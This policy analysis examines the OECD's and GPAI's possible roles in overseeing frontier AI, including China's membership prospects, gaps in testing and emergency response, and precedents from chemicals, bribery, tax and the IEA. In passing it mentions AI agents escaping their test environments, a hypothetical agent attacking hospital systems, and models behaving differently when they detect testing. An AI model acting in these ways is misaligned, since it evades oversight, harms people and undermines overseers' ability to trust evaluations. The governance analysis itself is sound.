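| Guest of the GPAI Council | An invitation that members support | Discussion of a particular subject with ministers |
| Observer in the Plenary | Consensus among GPAI members | Taking part in debates without a vote |
| Adherent to the Recommendation | Formal acceptance of its principles, including respect for human rights and democratic values | Hiroshima reports by Chinese companies |
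| GPAI member | Adherence, the other entry conditions, the fee and consensus | An equal say, including a veto |
| OECD member | Reviews by OECD committees and a unanimous decision by the OECD Council | A vote on Recommendations and Decisions |

OECD membership is the least realistic of these. Eight countries are trying to join, according to Mediafax's *Luca Niculescu explică avantajele aderării României la OCDE*, and China is not one of them. The OECD Council first decides to open talks. It then adopts a roadmap, and technical committees review the candidate's policies in depth, according to an OECD survey of Croatia. Members must agree unanimously to admit a candidate, and there is no deadline. Romania applied in 2004, but talks did not open until 2022, according to SeeNews' *OECD to open accession talks with Bulgaria, Croatia, Romania* and the OECD's account of the same round. It was still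 waiting to join in November 2026.

China could in principle join GPAI more quickly than the OECD. Members could cite the human-rights condition as an obvious reason to refuse, but having admitted Saudi Arabia and Egypt, they would find it harder to rely on that argument alone. The rivalry between China and the United States is probably a bigger obstacle. The United States joined GPAI in 2020 partly to counter Chinese influence over AI standards, and it could now veto a Chinese application by itself.

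American policy in 2026 has made an invitation to China even less likely. Lider's *SAD traži od saveznika da odaberu stranu u AI utrci*, citing Reuters, reports that the State Department drafted a letter warning 35 partner countries that they would lose their place in an American AI coalition if they joined a rival initiative led by Beijing. Reuters could not establish when the United States would send the letter or whether the text would change. Lider also names 23 countries that had signed the Pax Silica declaration, part of an American effort to secure supplies of chips and minerals for AI. Seventeen of them belong to GPAI. The draft does not seem to be aimed at GPAI, but governments that Washington is pressing to choose a side are unlikely to campaign for China's admission.

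The rival initiative is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which President Xi Jinping launched in July 2026. *29 دولة تتحد لتأسيس المنظمة العالمية للتعاون في الذكاء الاصطناعي* (جمال, 2026) reports that representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai, with the UN Secretary-General present. China is using the organisation to promote open AI models as an alternative to American technology, according to Lider. Only Kazakhstan had joined both the Chinese and American initiatives when Lider's report appeared.

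China therefore has less reason to apply to GPAI than it might have had in 2024. It can help write the founding texts of its own organisation, whereas in GPAI it would have to accept principles that OECD governments wrote and persuade 47 countries to agree to each new report. Countries that feel excluded from the OECD's work can also turn to China's organisation, which makes it riskier for the OECD to assume that they will eventually adopt its standards.

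Giving China observer status, or inviting it to discuss one subject, would require much less of both sides. Incident definitions would be a sensible place to start, because China could compare its own categories with the OECD's without accepting the Recommendation's language on democracy. Members would still have to agree to the invitation, so even this step would need American consent.

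## What frontier oversight needs beyond the OECD's present work

The OECD already does some of what a hub for frontier AI would do, but it does not test frontier models, check whether developers keep to an agreement, or have anyone on call for an emergency. Other bodies do some of this, though often only within one country or region.

| Job | What the OECD does | What it lacks | Who else does it |
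|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific assessment | Capability indicators and policy reports | Frequent updates and freedom from government approval | UN scientific panel, International AI Safety Report |
| Standard setting | Principles, definitions and guidance for companies | Thresholds for dangerous abilities | Technical standards bodies, the EU, developers |
| Company disclosure | Hiroshima reports | Power to require reports or verify them | The EU and California, by law |
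| Incident reporting | A news-based monitor and a common form | A confidential channel and a legal duty to report | EU and Californian regulators |
| Model testing | Articles and a catalogue of tools | Access to models, computing power, engineers and secrecy | National institutes, developers |
| Compliance checks | Surveys and peer reviews of governments | A precise agreement and the power to inspect | EU AI Office, within the EU |
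| Emergency response | No standing role | Staff on call, secure contacts and authority | Companies and national governments |

### Who assesses the science and writes the standards

Wallsten (2026), in *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development*, surveyed many of the bodies in this field. He heads the Technology Policy Institute, an American research group, and wants funders to create a new research institution, so he has a reason to stress the gaps in the existing ones. These are the main international efforts, with examples of their recent work:

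| Body | Mandate | Recent work |
|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | The panel assesses evidence on AI; the Dialogue gives governments a place to discuss its governance | Yoshua Bengio, the panel's co-chair, spoke to the Security Council in September 2026 |
| International AI Safety Report | Summarise the evidence on risks from general-purpose AI | A second edition in 2026 |
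| Network of national AI safety and security institutes | Coordinate testing and share methods | Tests by its members, including at least 16 models that the British institute examined before release |
| EU AI Office | Apply the AI Act to general-purpose models | OpenAI reported the takeover of a German website to EU regulators in 2026 |
| G7 | Agree on priorities among large advanced economies | Asked the OECD in December 2025 to make the Hiroshima reports easier to understand |
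| AI summits | Bring leaders together to make political commitments | The February 2026 summit in India, mostly on broad economic themes |

Governments have plenty of help with scientific assessment. More than 100 experts wrote the 2026 International AI Safety Report, with backing from over 30 countries. The UN created its panel, modeled on the IPCC, in August 2025. Bengio leads the report and co-chairs the panel, which should help the two avoid duplicating work.

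The OECD could probably afford to produce a similar assessment. According to Wallsten, the IPCC's budget is only $6 million to $8 million a year because it relies on unpaid experts. Independence would be harder to achieve. Wallsten says governments approve only the summaries of IPCC reports, whereas GPAI's Plenary must approve an entire report before the partnership can publish it in its own name.

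A third assessment would also be limited by a lack of research, as the existing ones are. The Safety Report found that twelve companies had published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025, but it could not establish whether those frameworks reduced risk. Expert panels summarise existing research, and very little exists on this question. Wallsten wants 14 resident scholars, on a budget of about $12 million a year, to produce some of the missing research.

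In standard setting, the OECD supplies broad principles and definitions, while other organisations write most of the technical detail. *Network architecture for global AI policy* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2025) cites a British count of some 254 AI standards in force or in preparation. The largest group came from a joint committee of two international standards organisations, which has members from 59 countries. Because there are so many standards, the OECD's comparisons of frameworks are useful to companies.

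The OECD leaves open how dangerous a model must be before its developer should stop, so developers mostly decide this for themselves and can change their minds. Wallsten reports that in February 2026 Anthropic, citing competitive pressure, dropped a categorical promise not to train models above certain capability thresholds without proven safeguards. Under its new policy, the company would delay development only if it led the field and judged the risk of catastrophe to be significant. A single company could not rewrite an international threshold, although the competitive pressure would remain.

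### Testing requires access and secrecy

National institutes do most government testing of AI models. The British institute also publishes Inspect, a set of evaluation tools that others can use. Wallsten lists the institute's budget as £100 million, about half the OECD's 2024 core budget for all its work. The sum may cover more than one year, but even a third of it would pay for a large new programme by OECD standards.

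*A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, an article on the OECD's AI website, presents better evaluation as a way to strengthen trust, security, adoption and governance. But the OECD has no laboratory or testing staff of its own to carry out such a plan.

Access and confidentiality may be bigger obstacles than money. Outsiders need the developer's permission to test a model before release, and they may learn things that would help an attacker, such as which prompts get the model to explain how to make a nerve agent. Like a confidential incident report, such a finding could not safely go to every GPAI member. The OECD could show the details to a few officials and give the other members a summary, but those members would then have to endorse conclusions they could not check.

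A national institute can work within a smaller group, and its government may already have people with security clearance. But the institute depends on that government's continued interest. The United States gave its AI Safety Institute $10 million, then in June 2025 renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and moved its mission away from safety. Wallsten concludes that the international network is only as durable as its least durable member.

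He says something similar happened to the British institute when the government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. This part of his argument is weak, because a narrower name does not show that the institute lost its staff or its access to models. He also cites the institute in his own inventory as proof that a government can build serious technical capacity.

The OECD might be more useful to these institutes as a secretariat than as another tester. Wallsten lists ten countries and the EU as the network's members, and all ten countries belong to GPAI. OECD staff could compare the institutes' methods and preserve their published work if a government lost interest. This would not require access to unreleased models, but the staff could not replace the tests lost if an institute closed.

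### Compliance and emergencies

The EU AI Office comes closest to checking whether frontier developers follow the rules, but its legal authority covers only companies that do business in the EU. A change that took effect on 27 July postponed some of the AI Act's duties, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The delay concerns high-risk uses of AI, so it does not directly weaken the Office's authority over the most capable models.

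Checking a worldwide agreement would require other methods. Researchers have suggested monitoring the use of large cloud computing services, looking for the energy use of large training runs, and tracking chips through the supply chain. Wallsten regards these methods as promising but unproven, and the trade in chips shows why. By his account, at least $1 billion worth of restricted chips reached China after April 2025 despite American export controls. In December 2025, an American operation exposed a smuggling network worth $160 million.

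The OECD's statisticians could help with verification, since GPAI already plans to collect live data on computing capacity, which would give inspectors a baseline. But figures that governments and companies supply voluntarily are least reliable when someone is trying to hide a data centre, which is when verification matters most.

No international body is responsible for handling AI emergencies. In IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge*, a former OECD chief of staff complains that nobody has settled who would be in charge if something went wrong with AI. When the UN Security Council discussed the subject in September 2026, many members were anxious that it not interfere with other UN agencies' work.

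Suppose that on a Saturday night an AI agent began attacking hospital computers in Portugal from servers in Canada. Someone would have to trace the attack, persuade the company involved to cut off the agent and warn other likely targets. Careful consultation among members, the OECD's usual strength, would be too slow to help much that weekend. But its staff could prepare a list of national contacts and a common way to describe such an attack, both of which governments need to agree on in advance.

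### Does economic work crowd out severe risks?

Wallsten's inventory criticises the OECD more generally as an example of how institutions drift towards easy work. He writes that it "monitors because monitoring is what the OECD does". A related worry is that an organisation with economic aims will focus mostly on the benefits of AI and too little on its worst dangers.

The OECD's *Digital Economy and Society Outlook 2026*, published in November, dealt largely with who uses digital technology and how to spread it. According to the Emirati news agency WAM (2026), 20% of firms with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, compared with 52% of firms with 250 or more. Among people aged 16 to 24, 68% used generative AI, compared with 14% of those aged 55 to 74. OECD Secretary-General Mathias Cormann presented the gap between firms as a problem for productivity and competitiveness.

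Cormann had made a similar case in a September article for Euronews. Newsit's *«Καμπανάκι» ΟΟΣΑ σε Ευρώπη* reported that he warned Europe against being slow to adopt AI, which he said could add up to 1.2 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade. He emphasized retraining workers instead of restricting the technology. That same month, the Security Council was discussing whether AI threatened human existence.

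The OECD's AI website gives a broader picture of its interests. The menu on the page *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* lists 13 subjects, apart from tools and reference material. Three (risk and accountability, incidents, and AI futures) are mainly about risks or the future of AI. Five, including health, government and the commercialisation of research, are mainly about using AI or its effects on work. The other five, such as data governance and computing, could belong to either group. The menu is a crude measure because it does not show how many people work on each subject.

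The choice of officials may contribute to the imbalance. WAM reports that 60% of the countries with a national digital strategy had put a dedicated digital ministry in charge of it by 2025, up from 24% in 2016. If these ministries also send delegates to OECD meetings on AI, many of the delegates will be officials whose job is to spread technology at home. Officials who work on weapons or intelligence are more likely to meet elsewhere.

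None of this proves that the OECD's economic work crowds out work on severe risks. Proving it would require evidence that the OECD dropped or refused a project on severe risks to make room for one on productivity. A large programme on adoption could help the OECD's work on risk by giving ministries in countries without frontier developers a reason to take part.

The OECD has paid more attention to severe risks in recent years. It added the clause on overriding and shutting down AI systems in 2024, and it uses the new Hiroshima questionnaire to ask companies about risk thresholds and the control of agents. *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* responds to the incidents in which agents escaped from their test environments. However, this work mostly consists of asking questions and collecting answers.

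Economic expertise is also more relevant to severe risks than the critics allow. One of the main fears about frontier AI is that competition will push companies to release systems before they are safe. Economists can help determine whether it does, and which rules would change companies' behaviour without driving them abroad. Wallsten's proposed institute would study such questions, which he says it could do without access to any company's models. The OECD could start such research with the kind of staff it already has, if its members agreed to put it in the programme of work.

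People also disagree about which risks count as severe. In the IPS Journal, the former OECD chief of staff criticises the Security Council for concentrating on the technology and leaving out AI's effects on jobs and inequality, arguing that these can be just as serious as losing control of AI agents. On this view, much of the OECD's economic work addresses severe risks, though its priorities look wrong to someone worried mainly about cyberattacks and weapons.

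### What governments did after the incidents of 2026

Governments responded to the year's incidents mostly by creating new arrangements. On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) lists the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The accord calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). It is voluntary and has no legal force.

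On paper, the accord goes further than the Hiroshima framework in one important respect, because it asks companies to hire an auditor and the OECD does not. Meta and xAI have also signed it, though neither has published a Hiroshima report. But signing a general promise is much easier than answering 31 questions in public, and the value of the audits will depend on who sees the results.

Four days earlier, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States had announced a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue with China. Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported that the next exchange was due by November. The two governments used different names for the talks, which China called the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Still, of these arrangements, the incident channel comes closest to preparing for an emergency, and it connects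 the two countries where an early warning would probably matter most.

It is unclear whether the OECD has any part in either arrangement, but the reported terms leave it little to do. Under the accord, companies and their auditors would do the checking, and someone chosen by Trump would oversee it. The dialogue is between two governments, one of which is not an OECD member. The OECD could still help in small ways. It could use its Hiroshima questionnaire to ask companies to publish a summary of their audits, and it could offer its incident definitions to both sides of the dialogue.

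Finland, Norway and more than 20 other countries have proposed something more ambitious, according to IPS Journal: common safety protocols, compulsory risk assessments before release, independent evaluations and an international agency to oversee frontier AI. The OECD does not do most of these things. Finland and Norway are both OECD members, so even governments that know the organisation well evidently think its present work is not enough.

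### A network or a centre

Kerry and colleagues favour a distributed "network of networks", with the OECD as one of several hubs, over bringing the many bodies at work under one authority. Their model is the internet, where data can take another route when a connection fails. They argue that a dispute in one forum need not stop progress in the others, and that overlapping projects let governments find out which approaches work.

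Wyckoff, the former OECD director, is one of the paper's four authors. In his earlier Brookings article, he called the merged GPAI "a critical node in the overall network". He argued that the network acts as a kind of secretariat for groups such as the G7, whose presidency changes every year. This fits the Hiroshima framework, which the OECD kept going under several presidencies.

Kerry and colleagues also expect a network to react faster than a central body. They say the Hiroshima process, the Bletchley Declaration and two sets of voluntary commitments all came within six months of ChatGPT's release. The G7 did launch the Hiroshima process in May 2023, about six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but the Code of Conduct and the Bletchley Declaration took about 11 months, which is still quick for diplomacy.

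The comparison with the internet works better for some jobs than for others, because duplication protects against failure only when one body can replace another. If the OECD stopped promoting its AI principles, governments could use UNESCO's or choose from the 200 or so sets of principles and guidelines that a 2023 study counted. But if the British institute lost its access to a developer's models, a smaller institute in another country could take over only with the developer's consent and enough skilled engineers. This difference explains much of the disagreement between Kerry and colleagues, who see networks as resilient, and Wallsten, who sees the network of institutes as fragile.

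Harris and Deb (2024), in *Philanthropy's Urgent Opportunity to Create the Interim International AI Institution*, want a central body to coordinate national efforts because they worry that differing laws let companies move, or threaten to move, to places with weaker rules. Governments are slow to found institutions, so Harris and Deb propose that foundations fund one immediately, for tens of millions of dollars over three years. Its 50 to 60 experts would help legislators write compatible laws and design a trial version of a global AI licensing system. The United Nations could then take over the institution.

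Harris and Deb give the OECD surprisingly little attention in their plan. They claim that no intergovernmental body played a role in AI governance, although they take their definition of AI from the OECD. Some of the help they want to give legislators resembles what the OECD already offers, and expanding that work would probably be cheaper than starting from scratch. But a licensing system would first require OECD members to agree that developers should need a licence.

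Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) take a more cautious view in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, based on the history of trade and environmental agreements. A central body can have more influence over states and reduce the cost of attending many meetings, which is a particular burden for poor countries and civil society groups. It can also prevent contradictory policies. For example, the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to protect the ozone layer, encouraged countries to replace harmful chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons, which are potent greenhouse gases. Governments took decades to resolve the conflict with climate policy.

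But central bodies have often been slow. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to negotiate a 26% cut in tariffs. The trade round that began in 1986 took 91 months to produce a 38% cut among 125 parties. Cihon and colleagues also warn that a central body gives lobbyists a single target, and that a poorly performing one can block better alternatives. It must also usually choose between strict rules and wide membership. They conclude that a badly designed central body could be worse than none.

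If the OECD became the centre in its present form, it would have several of these weaknesses and few of the strengths. The need for consensus would slow it down, and its recommendations would lack the force that made the World Trade Organization influential. Lobbying could also be a problem. Cihon and colleagues observe that leading AI firms joined the OECD's expert group but seemed to prioritise UN meetings less. The firms' participation gives the OECD knowledge it needs, but it may also mean that they prefer a forum that cannot bind them.

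Under the network approach of Kerry and colleagues, the OECD would need no new powers. It could keep working on definitions, company reports and comparisons of national policy, and leave testing to bodies with access to models. But nobody in a network has to make sure that every job gets done. The number of forums has grown for years, and they have produced many sets of principles, but there is still no one to call in an emergency outside working hours.

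Cihon and colleagues suggested looking for such gaps before deciding whether to centralise. An existing body would regularly review whether organisations' rules conflict, whether the organisations coordinate, and whether any problems go unaddressed. They named two candidates, the OECD's AI Policy Observatory and a UN coordination board. The task would suit the OECD, which already collects policies from more than 80 jurisdictions, although it would have to report on its own shortcomings as well as other organisations'.

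Such a review would take time, and Wallsten cites work by Steven Callander that suggests why delay could be harmful. Callander describes the regulation of a new industry as a race between policymakers, who are learning enough to act, and companies, which are gaining the political power to shape the rules in their favour.

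## Precedents for a stronger OECD role

Governments would need to do more than review gaps to win the race that Callander describes. The OECD has sometimes gone well beyond reviews and advice. Its members have bound themselves to rules on chemicals, made its staff central to a bribery treaty and a tax agreement, and placed agencies with their own powers within the organisation.

### Chemical tests that members must accept

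The OECD began its work on chemicals in 1971 with a few substances that governments already knew to be harmful. In 1973, the OECD Council adopted a Decision restricting the use of PCBs, a group of toxic industrial chemicals. The OECD's *International Regulatory Co-operation in Competition Law and Chemical Safety* calls this the first concerted international action to control the risks of specific chemicals. So the OECD has restricted a dangerous product before, but its members did not see PCBs as the key to economic and military power.

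Thousands of new chemical products were reaching the market every year, and governments could not keep dealing with one substance at a time, so they turned to common test methods. The OECD's *Decision of the Council concerning the Mutual Acceptance of Data* (1981) is the basis of that system. Each member country must accept test data from any other member when it assesses a chemical, provided the laboratory followed OECD test methods and quality standards.

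Suppose a company tests a new pesticide in France. Japanese regulators can't make it repeat the test in Japan, but they can still ask for other kinds of data, interpret the French results differently, or ban the pesticide. Governments therefore gave up very little control over what they allow on their markets, which probably made a binding rule much easier to accept.

The system's Test Guidelines contain more than 160 methods, including ones for measuring how toxic a chemical is or how quickly it breaks down in the environment. The principles of Good Laboratory Practice cover how a laboratory plans, carries out, records and archives a study. According to the OECD, this practice developed in the 1970s after American drug regulators received fraudulent safety studies. Each study has a director responsible for it, and quality assurance staff who take no part in the study check that the laboratory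 follows the rules.

Governments also inspect the laboratories. In 1989 the OECD Council required members to set up monitoring programmes that inspect laboratories and audit studies. The Government of Canada notes that the same act limited mutual acceptance to countries with a monitoring authority. Every ten years, inspectors from other countries visit and evaluate each national programme. The OECD organises these evaluations but has no laboratory inspectors of its own.

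Since 1997, countries outside the OECD have been able to join on the same terms. Argentina, Brazil, India, Malaysia, Singapore, South Africa and Thailand are full adherents, so they and the other participants must accept each other's data.

The OECD estimated in 2019 that its chemicals programme saves governments and industry about €309 million a year, after costs of more than €8 million. Nearly two thirds of the savings come from pesticide tests that companies do not have to repeat. Testing one new active ingredient costs about €21.5 million. The programme also spares more than 32,000 laboratory animals a year.

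The OECD runs the programme and produced these figures itself. It assumed, based on industry surveys, that without the programme a second country would reject 30% of foreign test data on industrial chemicals and 35% on pesticides and biocides. If the true shares were only half as large, the programme would still save about €150 million a year.

The OECD attributes the success partly to strong support from industry and to binding rules. Members also already assessed chemicals in much the same way, which helped. But the OECD worries that chemical production is moving to countries outside its membership, and that consensus will take longer to reach as the subject gets more complex and more countries take part.

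China is notably absent from the seven full adherents, but Bergeson & Campbell's *China in talks to join the OECD system*, a law firm's article, says that it was discussing becoming a provisional adherent. China would have to monitor its laboratories and accept foreign data, which could conflict with its own requirement that companies carry out certain environmental tests in China. The talks are still a useful precedent for AI because they dealt with a technical arrangement that China could join without becoming an OECD member or accepting a text on democratic values.

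### Could governments accept each other's AI tests?

Under an AI version of this system, Canada, Korea and Brazil could use the British institute's tests of a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks instead of each asking the developer for access. The developer would expose its model to fewer outsiders. Countries without a testing institute would get information they could not produce themselves, and each government would still decide what to do about the model.

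The comparison is weakest where it matters most, in the tests themselves.

| | Chemicals | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| What the laboratory tests | A substance with stable properties | A model that the developer may change soon afterwards |
| Methods | More than 160 agreed methods | No comparable agreed set |
| Repeating a test | Another qualified laboratory can do it | Requires the developer's permission and the same model version, prompts and tools |
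| Why companies pay for tests | Many governments require the data | Mostly company policy, with legal duties in a few places |
| Checks on the tester | National inspectors, whom foreign inspectors evaluate | No comparable international system |

Frontier AI evaluations are harder to replicate across countries than chemical tests. Chemists in different countries can buy the same compound and follow the same instructions, but the result of a frontier evaluation depends on how testers word the task, which tools they give the model, how long they let it work and whether the developer's safeguards are switched on. If the model fails, it may lack the ability, or the testers may not have found how to elicit it. A model may also behave differently when it can tell that it is being tested.

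Before governments could promise to accept each other's evaluations, they would need at least one kind of test that gives the same result whoever runs it. They could start with a narrow test, such as whether a fixed version of a model, with its safeguards on, will give detailed help with a set list of dangerous tasks. Two or three national institutes would run the test separately and compare results. If the results often differed, governments required to accept the data would be relying on numbers that reflected the testers' skill as much as the model's abilities.

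Rules like Good Laboratory Practice could come sooner because they cover how people carry out a test and keep records, whichever test they use. An AI testing team could be required to keep the exact model version, the prompts, the tools and the complete logs, including failed attempts. Someone outside the team would check its report. Developers do much of the testing of their own models, so the old problem of companies submitting unreliable safety studies could recur. Good records would let an outsider find out how a developer got its result, though they would not fix a poor test.

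Companies would also need a reason to want the system. In chemicals, mutual acceptance saves money because many governments would otherwise make companies repeat the same expensive tests. Few governments require any tests of a frontier model before release, so there is little duplication to remove. The EU does require developers of the most capable models to evaluate them. If another large market introduced a similar requirement, developers might well ask for mutual acceptance.

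The scheme would also have to work faster. Since 2018, the OECD Council has let its chemicals committee update the test methods without a Council decision, and the OECD has amended them in most years both before and since. Frontier evaluations would need at least that much delegation, probably with several updates a year. A ten-year cycle for checking the inspectors would be far too slow, because a testing team could change its methods and most of its staff many times between visits.

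Confidentiality would add a problem that the chemicals system was not designed to handle. A government that could not see the prompts behind a finding would have to trust the institute that ran the test, which would be easier if its own inspectors had examined how the institute works.

The OECD's work on chemicals also suggests a smaller first step. In 1982, OECD countries agreed that governments should have enough information to assess a new chemical before it went on sale. A Council Recommendation then listed the minimum data, and most members began requiring companies to notify them of new chemicals. For frontier AI, a similar Recommendation could list what a developer should tell its government before releasing a model: which dangerous abilities it tested for, how it tested for them, what it found and what it left out. The Hiroshima questionnaire already covers some of this. Governments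 would have to put the requirement into national law, but they would not have to wait for perfect tests or accept another country's results.

### Reviews that no country can veto

Governments adopted the Anti-Bribery Convention as a treaty instead of an OECD Decision. It dates from 1997, took effect in 1999 and now binds all 38 OECD members and eight other countries. Each must make it a crime to bribe foreign officials in international business.

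If a country punishes its exporters for paying bribes and other countries do not, its exporters may lose contracts. The United States banned foreign bribery in 1977 and was central to creating the OECD Anti-Bribery Convention twenty years later. A government that regulated its own frontier AI developers strictly would have a similar reason to want others to follow.

Parties to the OECD Anti-Bribery Convention review one another in phases, first checking whether a country has suitable laws and then how well it enforces them. Reviewers visit the country and also hear from companies, academics and civil society. The OECD's Working Group on Bribery follows a rule it calls "consensus minus one", which prevents the country under review from blocking the report, and the group publishes every report. In GPAI's Plenary, by contrast, a government could veto criticism of itself.

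The group follows up with countries after reviewing them. When it adopted its report on Belgium in March 2025, it told the country to report on its progress two years later, according to the OECD's *Public Summary Record* (2025). If a country does too little, the group can issue a press release or send a high-level mission, but it cannot impose fines.

The results are substantial but uneven. By the end of 2024, the parties had convicted or otherwise sanctioned at least 752 people and 315 companies for foreign bribery in criminal proceedings, according to the OECD's *5 key data insights on how the worlds largest economies are combatting* (2026). They had also imposed 201 administrative and civil sanctions. But 16 of the 46 parties had reported no sanctions of any kind. The number of people sanctioned in criminal cases fell from about 30 a year between 1999 and 2021 to about 22 a year between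 2022 and 2024.

Transparency International, which compares enforcement with trade, is even more critical. *Exporting Corruption 2022* (2022) classed only Switzerland and the United States, which together accounted for 11.8% of world exports, as active enforcers. The study covered 43 parties and four other large exporters, and placed 38 of these 47 in its two lowest categories.

Countries also ignore much of the advice they receive. By its follow-up review, Italy had fully carried out 18 of its recommendations, partly carried out seven and not carried out 23, according to National Law Review's *Italy’s Failure to Uphold Anti-Bribery Convention Exposed by OECD Report* (2025). Spain had fully carried out 15 of 70 and had not carried out 34, according to National Law Review's *Spain’s Wavering Commitment to Anti-Corruption Enforcement* (2025). The reviews produce precise and embarrassing information,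 but the embarrassment evidently wasn't enough to make these two wealthy governments fully carry out most of their recommendations.

Enforcement depended heavily on the United States, which became a problem in 2025 when the Trump administration paused enforcement of the American law. Bonucci, a former OECD official who had overseen the drafting of the Convention, and two former chairs of the Working Group objected in a letter to the US attorney general, according to the International Bar Association's *Trump’s ‘America First’ stamp on foreign bribery enforcement*. The pause ended on 10 June, but the National Law Review (2025) reported later that year that the administration had not opened any new cases. An AI agreement would probably be at least as vulnerable to a change of US policy, since so many frontier developers are American.

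The OECD could still borrow the review method. Teams from other countries could examine whether a government knows what its frontier developers are doing, whether it has staff able to test a model, and whether it has ever used its powers to stop a release. Reviewers would need access to officials and documents, but not to the models. Members would first have to give up their veto over reports about themselves. They needed a treaty to do this for bribery, and there is no sign that they are about to do it for AI.

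### The global minimum tax and the American exemption

The OECD has brought far more countries into its work on tax than into its work on AI. The Inclusive Framework on Base Erosion and Profit Shifting, which the OECD runs with the G20, has 147 members, almost four times as many as the OECD. It deals with how multinational companies move profits to low-tax places. In July 2021, 130 countries backed its plan for a minimum corporate tax rate of 15%. The plan was a political agreement, so countries had to put the rules into their own laws.

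The design gives countries a reason to take part. Suppose a German group earns €100 million in a country that taxes it at 5%. That country can raise the tax to 15% and collect roughly another €10 million. If it doesn't, Germany can collect the money. If Germany doesn't either, other countries where the group does business can. A tax haven that stays out therefore gains less from its low rate.

This creates pressure without an international inspector or a court. Governments could similarly agree to keep an AI model off their markets until its developer met certain testing requirements. The developer would then gain less by moving to a country with weak rules. But the tax rules start from company accounts and an agreed rate, and governments have no equally clear measure of whether a frontier model is safe enough.

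The tax agreement also shows what can happen when the largest participant objects. The Trump administration demanded an exemption for American companies. In June 2025 the rest of the G7 agreed, and in return the US Treasury secretary persuaded Republicans in Congress to drop a proposed "revenge tax", according to Transport Topics. The official justification was that the United States already had adequate minimum taxes, as Mayer Brown's *OECD Pillar Two side by side system and new safe harbors* (2026) explains.

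The Inclusive Framework adopted the exemption on 5 January 2026. The Government of Ireland's *OECD Side-by-Side Agreement Statement* (2026) describes the package as delivering on the G7's statement. The G7 governments had made the main decision, and the Framework's 147 members worked out how to apply it. EY's *OECD releases 'side-by-side' arrangement exempting US multinationals* (2026) reports that, under the new rules, neither a parent company's home country nor third countries can use the minimum tax to collect the shortfall from American groups. The change applies to financial years starting in 2026 or later.

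The rest of the system survived. A country where an American group earns profits can still collect the top-up itself, and Wolters Kluwer's *The Side-by-Side Package and the fate of the Global Minimum Tax* treats a renewed commitment to this rule as part of what other countries got in return. Milin and Georges, in *The OECD’s “Side-by-Side” System Preserves, But Weakens, the Global Minimum Tax*, find the result flawed but better than abandoning the tax. That seems right for tax, because collecting some of the money is better than collecting none. A similar exemption would do more damage to an agreement on frontier AI, because if American developers could release models under American rules alone, other countries would remain exposed to many of the systems the agreement was meant to cover.

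### Why many countries took tax to the United Nations

The complaint that rich countries write the rules persisted even though the OECD's tax framework had 147 members. In 2023 Nigeria, acting for the 54 African states at the United Nations, won a vote of 125 to 48 to begin moving international tax rulemaking there. Waris (2026) argues in *Africa is writing the global tax rules* that much the same group of mainly rich countries drew up the OECD's minimum tax, even though many others later supported it.

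The disagreement is about money as well as seats. Lyla Latif, who teaches law at the University of Nairobi, says in taz's *Juristin über UN-Steuerverhandlungen* that the OECD's model agreement of the 1960s favoured taxing companies where they are based. Many African governments want more of the tax to go to the countries where companies do business or have their users. Those governments could hardly win that change just by joining a forum that had started from the opposite position.

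Opposition at the United Nations has softened. The economist Thomas Piketty writes in *Un accordo sulle tasse può cambiare il mondo* (Internazionale, 2026) that a 2024 resolution again received 125 votes, with nine countries against and 46 abstaining, including the European countries. The tax treaty talks are open to all 193 UN members. A sixth round began in Nairobi on 30 November 2026 with a full draft already prepared, and the General Assembly is due to vote on the treaty in September 2027.

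A simple majority will be enough to adopt the UN tax treaty, according to Valori's *Una Cop sulla cooperazione fiscale?*, so rich countries will not have a veto, though they can still refuse to ratify it. The United States is staying out, and Valori reports fears of a "tax jungle" in which poorer countries apply one set of rules and richer countries another. The OECD kept the United States in its agreement by exempting American companies, while the UN process may produce a more representative treaty that does not cover the United States.

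Something similar has already begun in AI, where China founded its own cooperation organisation in 2026. To avoid a split over frontier standards, the OECD would probably have to invite other countries before drafting begins. Many tax negotiators did not think that a seat in a large forum made up for having had no say in its starting point.

### Agencies under the OECD's roof

Governments could also attach a separate body to the OECD, with its own members and rules. They have done this in different ways with the International Energy Agency (IEA), the Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA) and the Financial Action Task Force (FATF).

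The International Energy Agency (IEA) is the best precedent for emergency response. Oil-importing countries created it in 1974, after the 1973 oil crisis. It operates within the OECD framework but has its own treaty and governing board, which can take some decisions by weighted majority. Members that import oil must hold stocks equal to at least 90 days of net imports. In 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, IEA members agreed to release more than 180 million barrels in two joint actions.

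The IEA's emergency oil stock system works because oil is easy to measure and because governments either own the stocks or can order companies to release them. An AI emergency body would need equally concrete actions for its members to take. Each government could, for example, keep the legal power to order a cloud provider to cut off a runaway AI agent, and have a duty officer who could use that power at any hour. The IEA's members made their own preparations only after a crisis had hurt their economies.

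The Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA) is more useful as a precedent for research. Its membership differs from the OECD's and includes Argentina and Romania. Interested members can pay for a joint project, such as a series of reactor safety experiments, and share the results among themselves. A few AI institutes could pool money and computing power in the same way to develop repeatable evaluations. They could keep sensitive results within the group, and countries outside it would not need to approve every report.

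Of these precedents, the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) has the loosest connection to the OECD and possibly the most influence. The G7 set it up in 1989 to fight money laundering. Its secretariat works at the OECD's headquarters, but it has its own mandate and members, including China and India. Members assess countries against its recommendations, which are not a treaty, and publicly list those with serious weaknesses. Banks may then treat business with a listed country as riskier, and governments often change their laws to get off the list.

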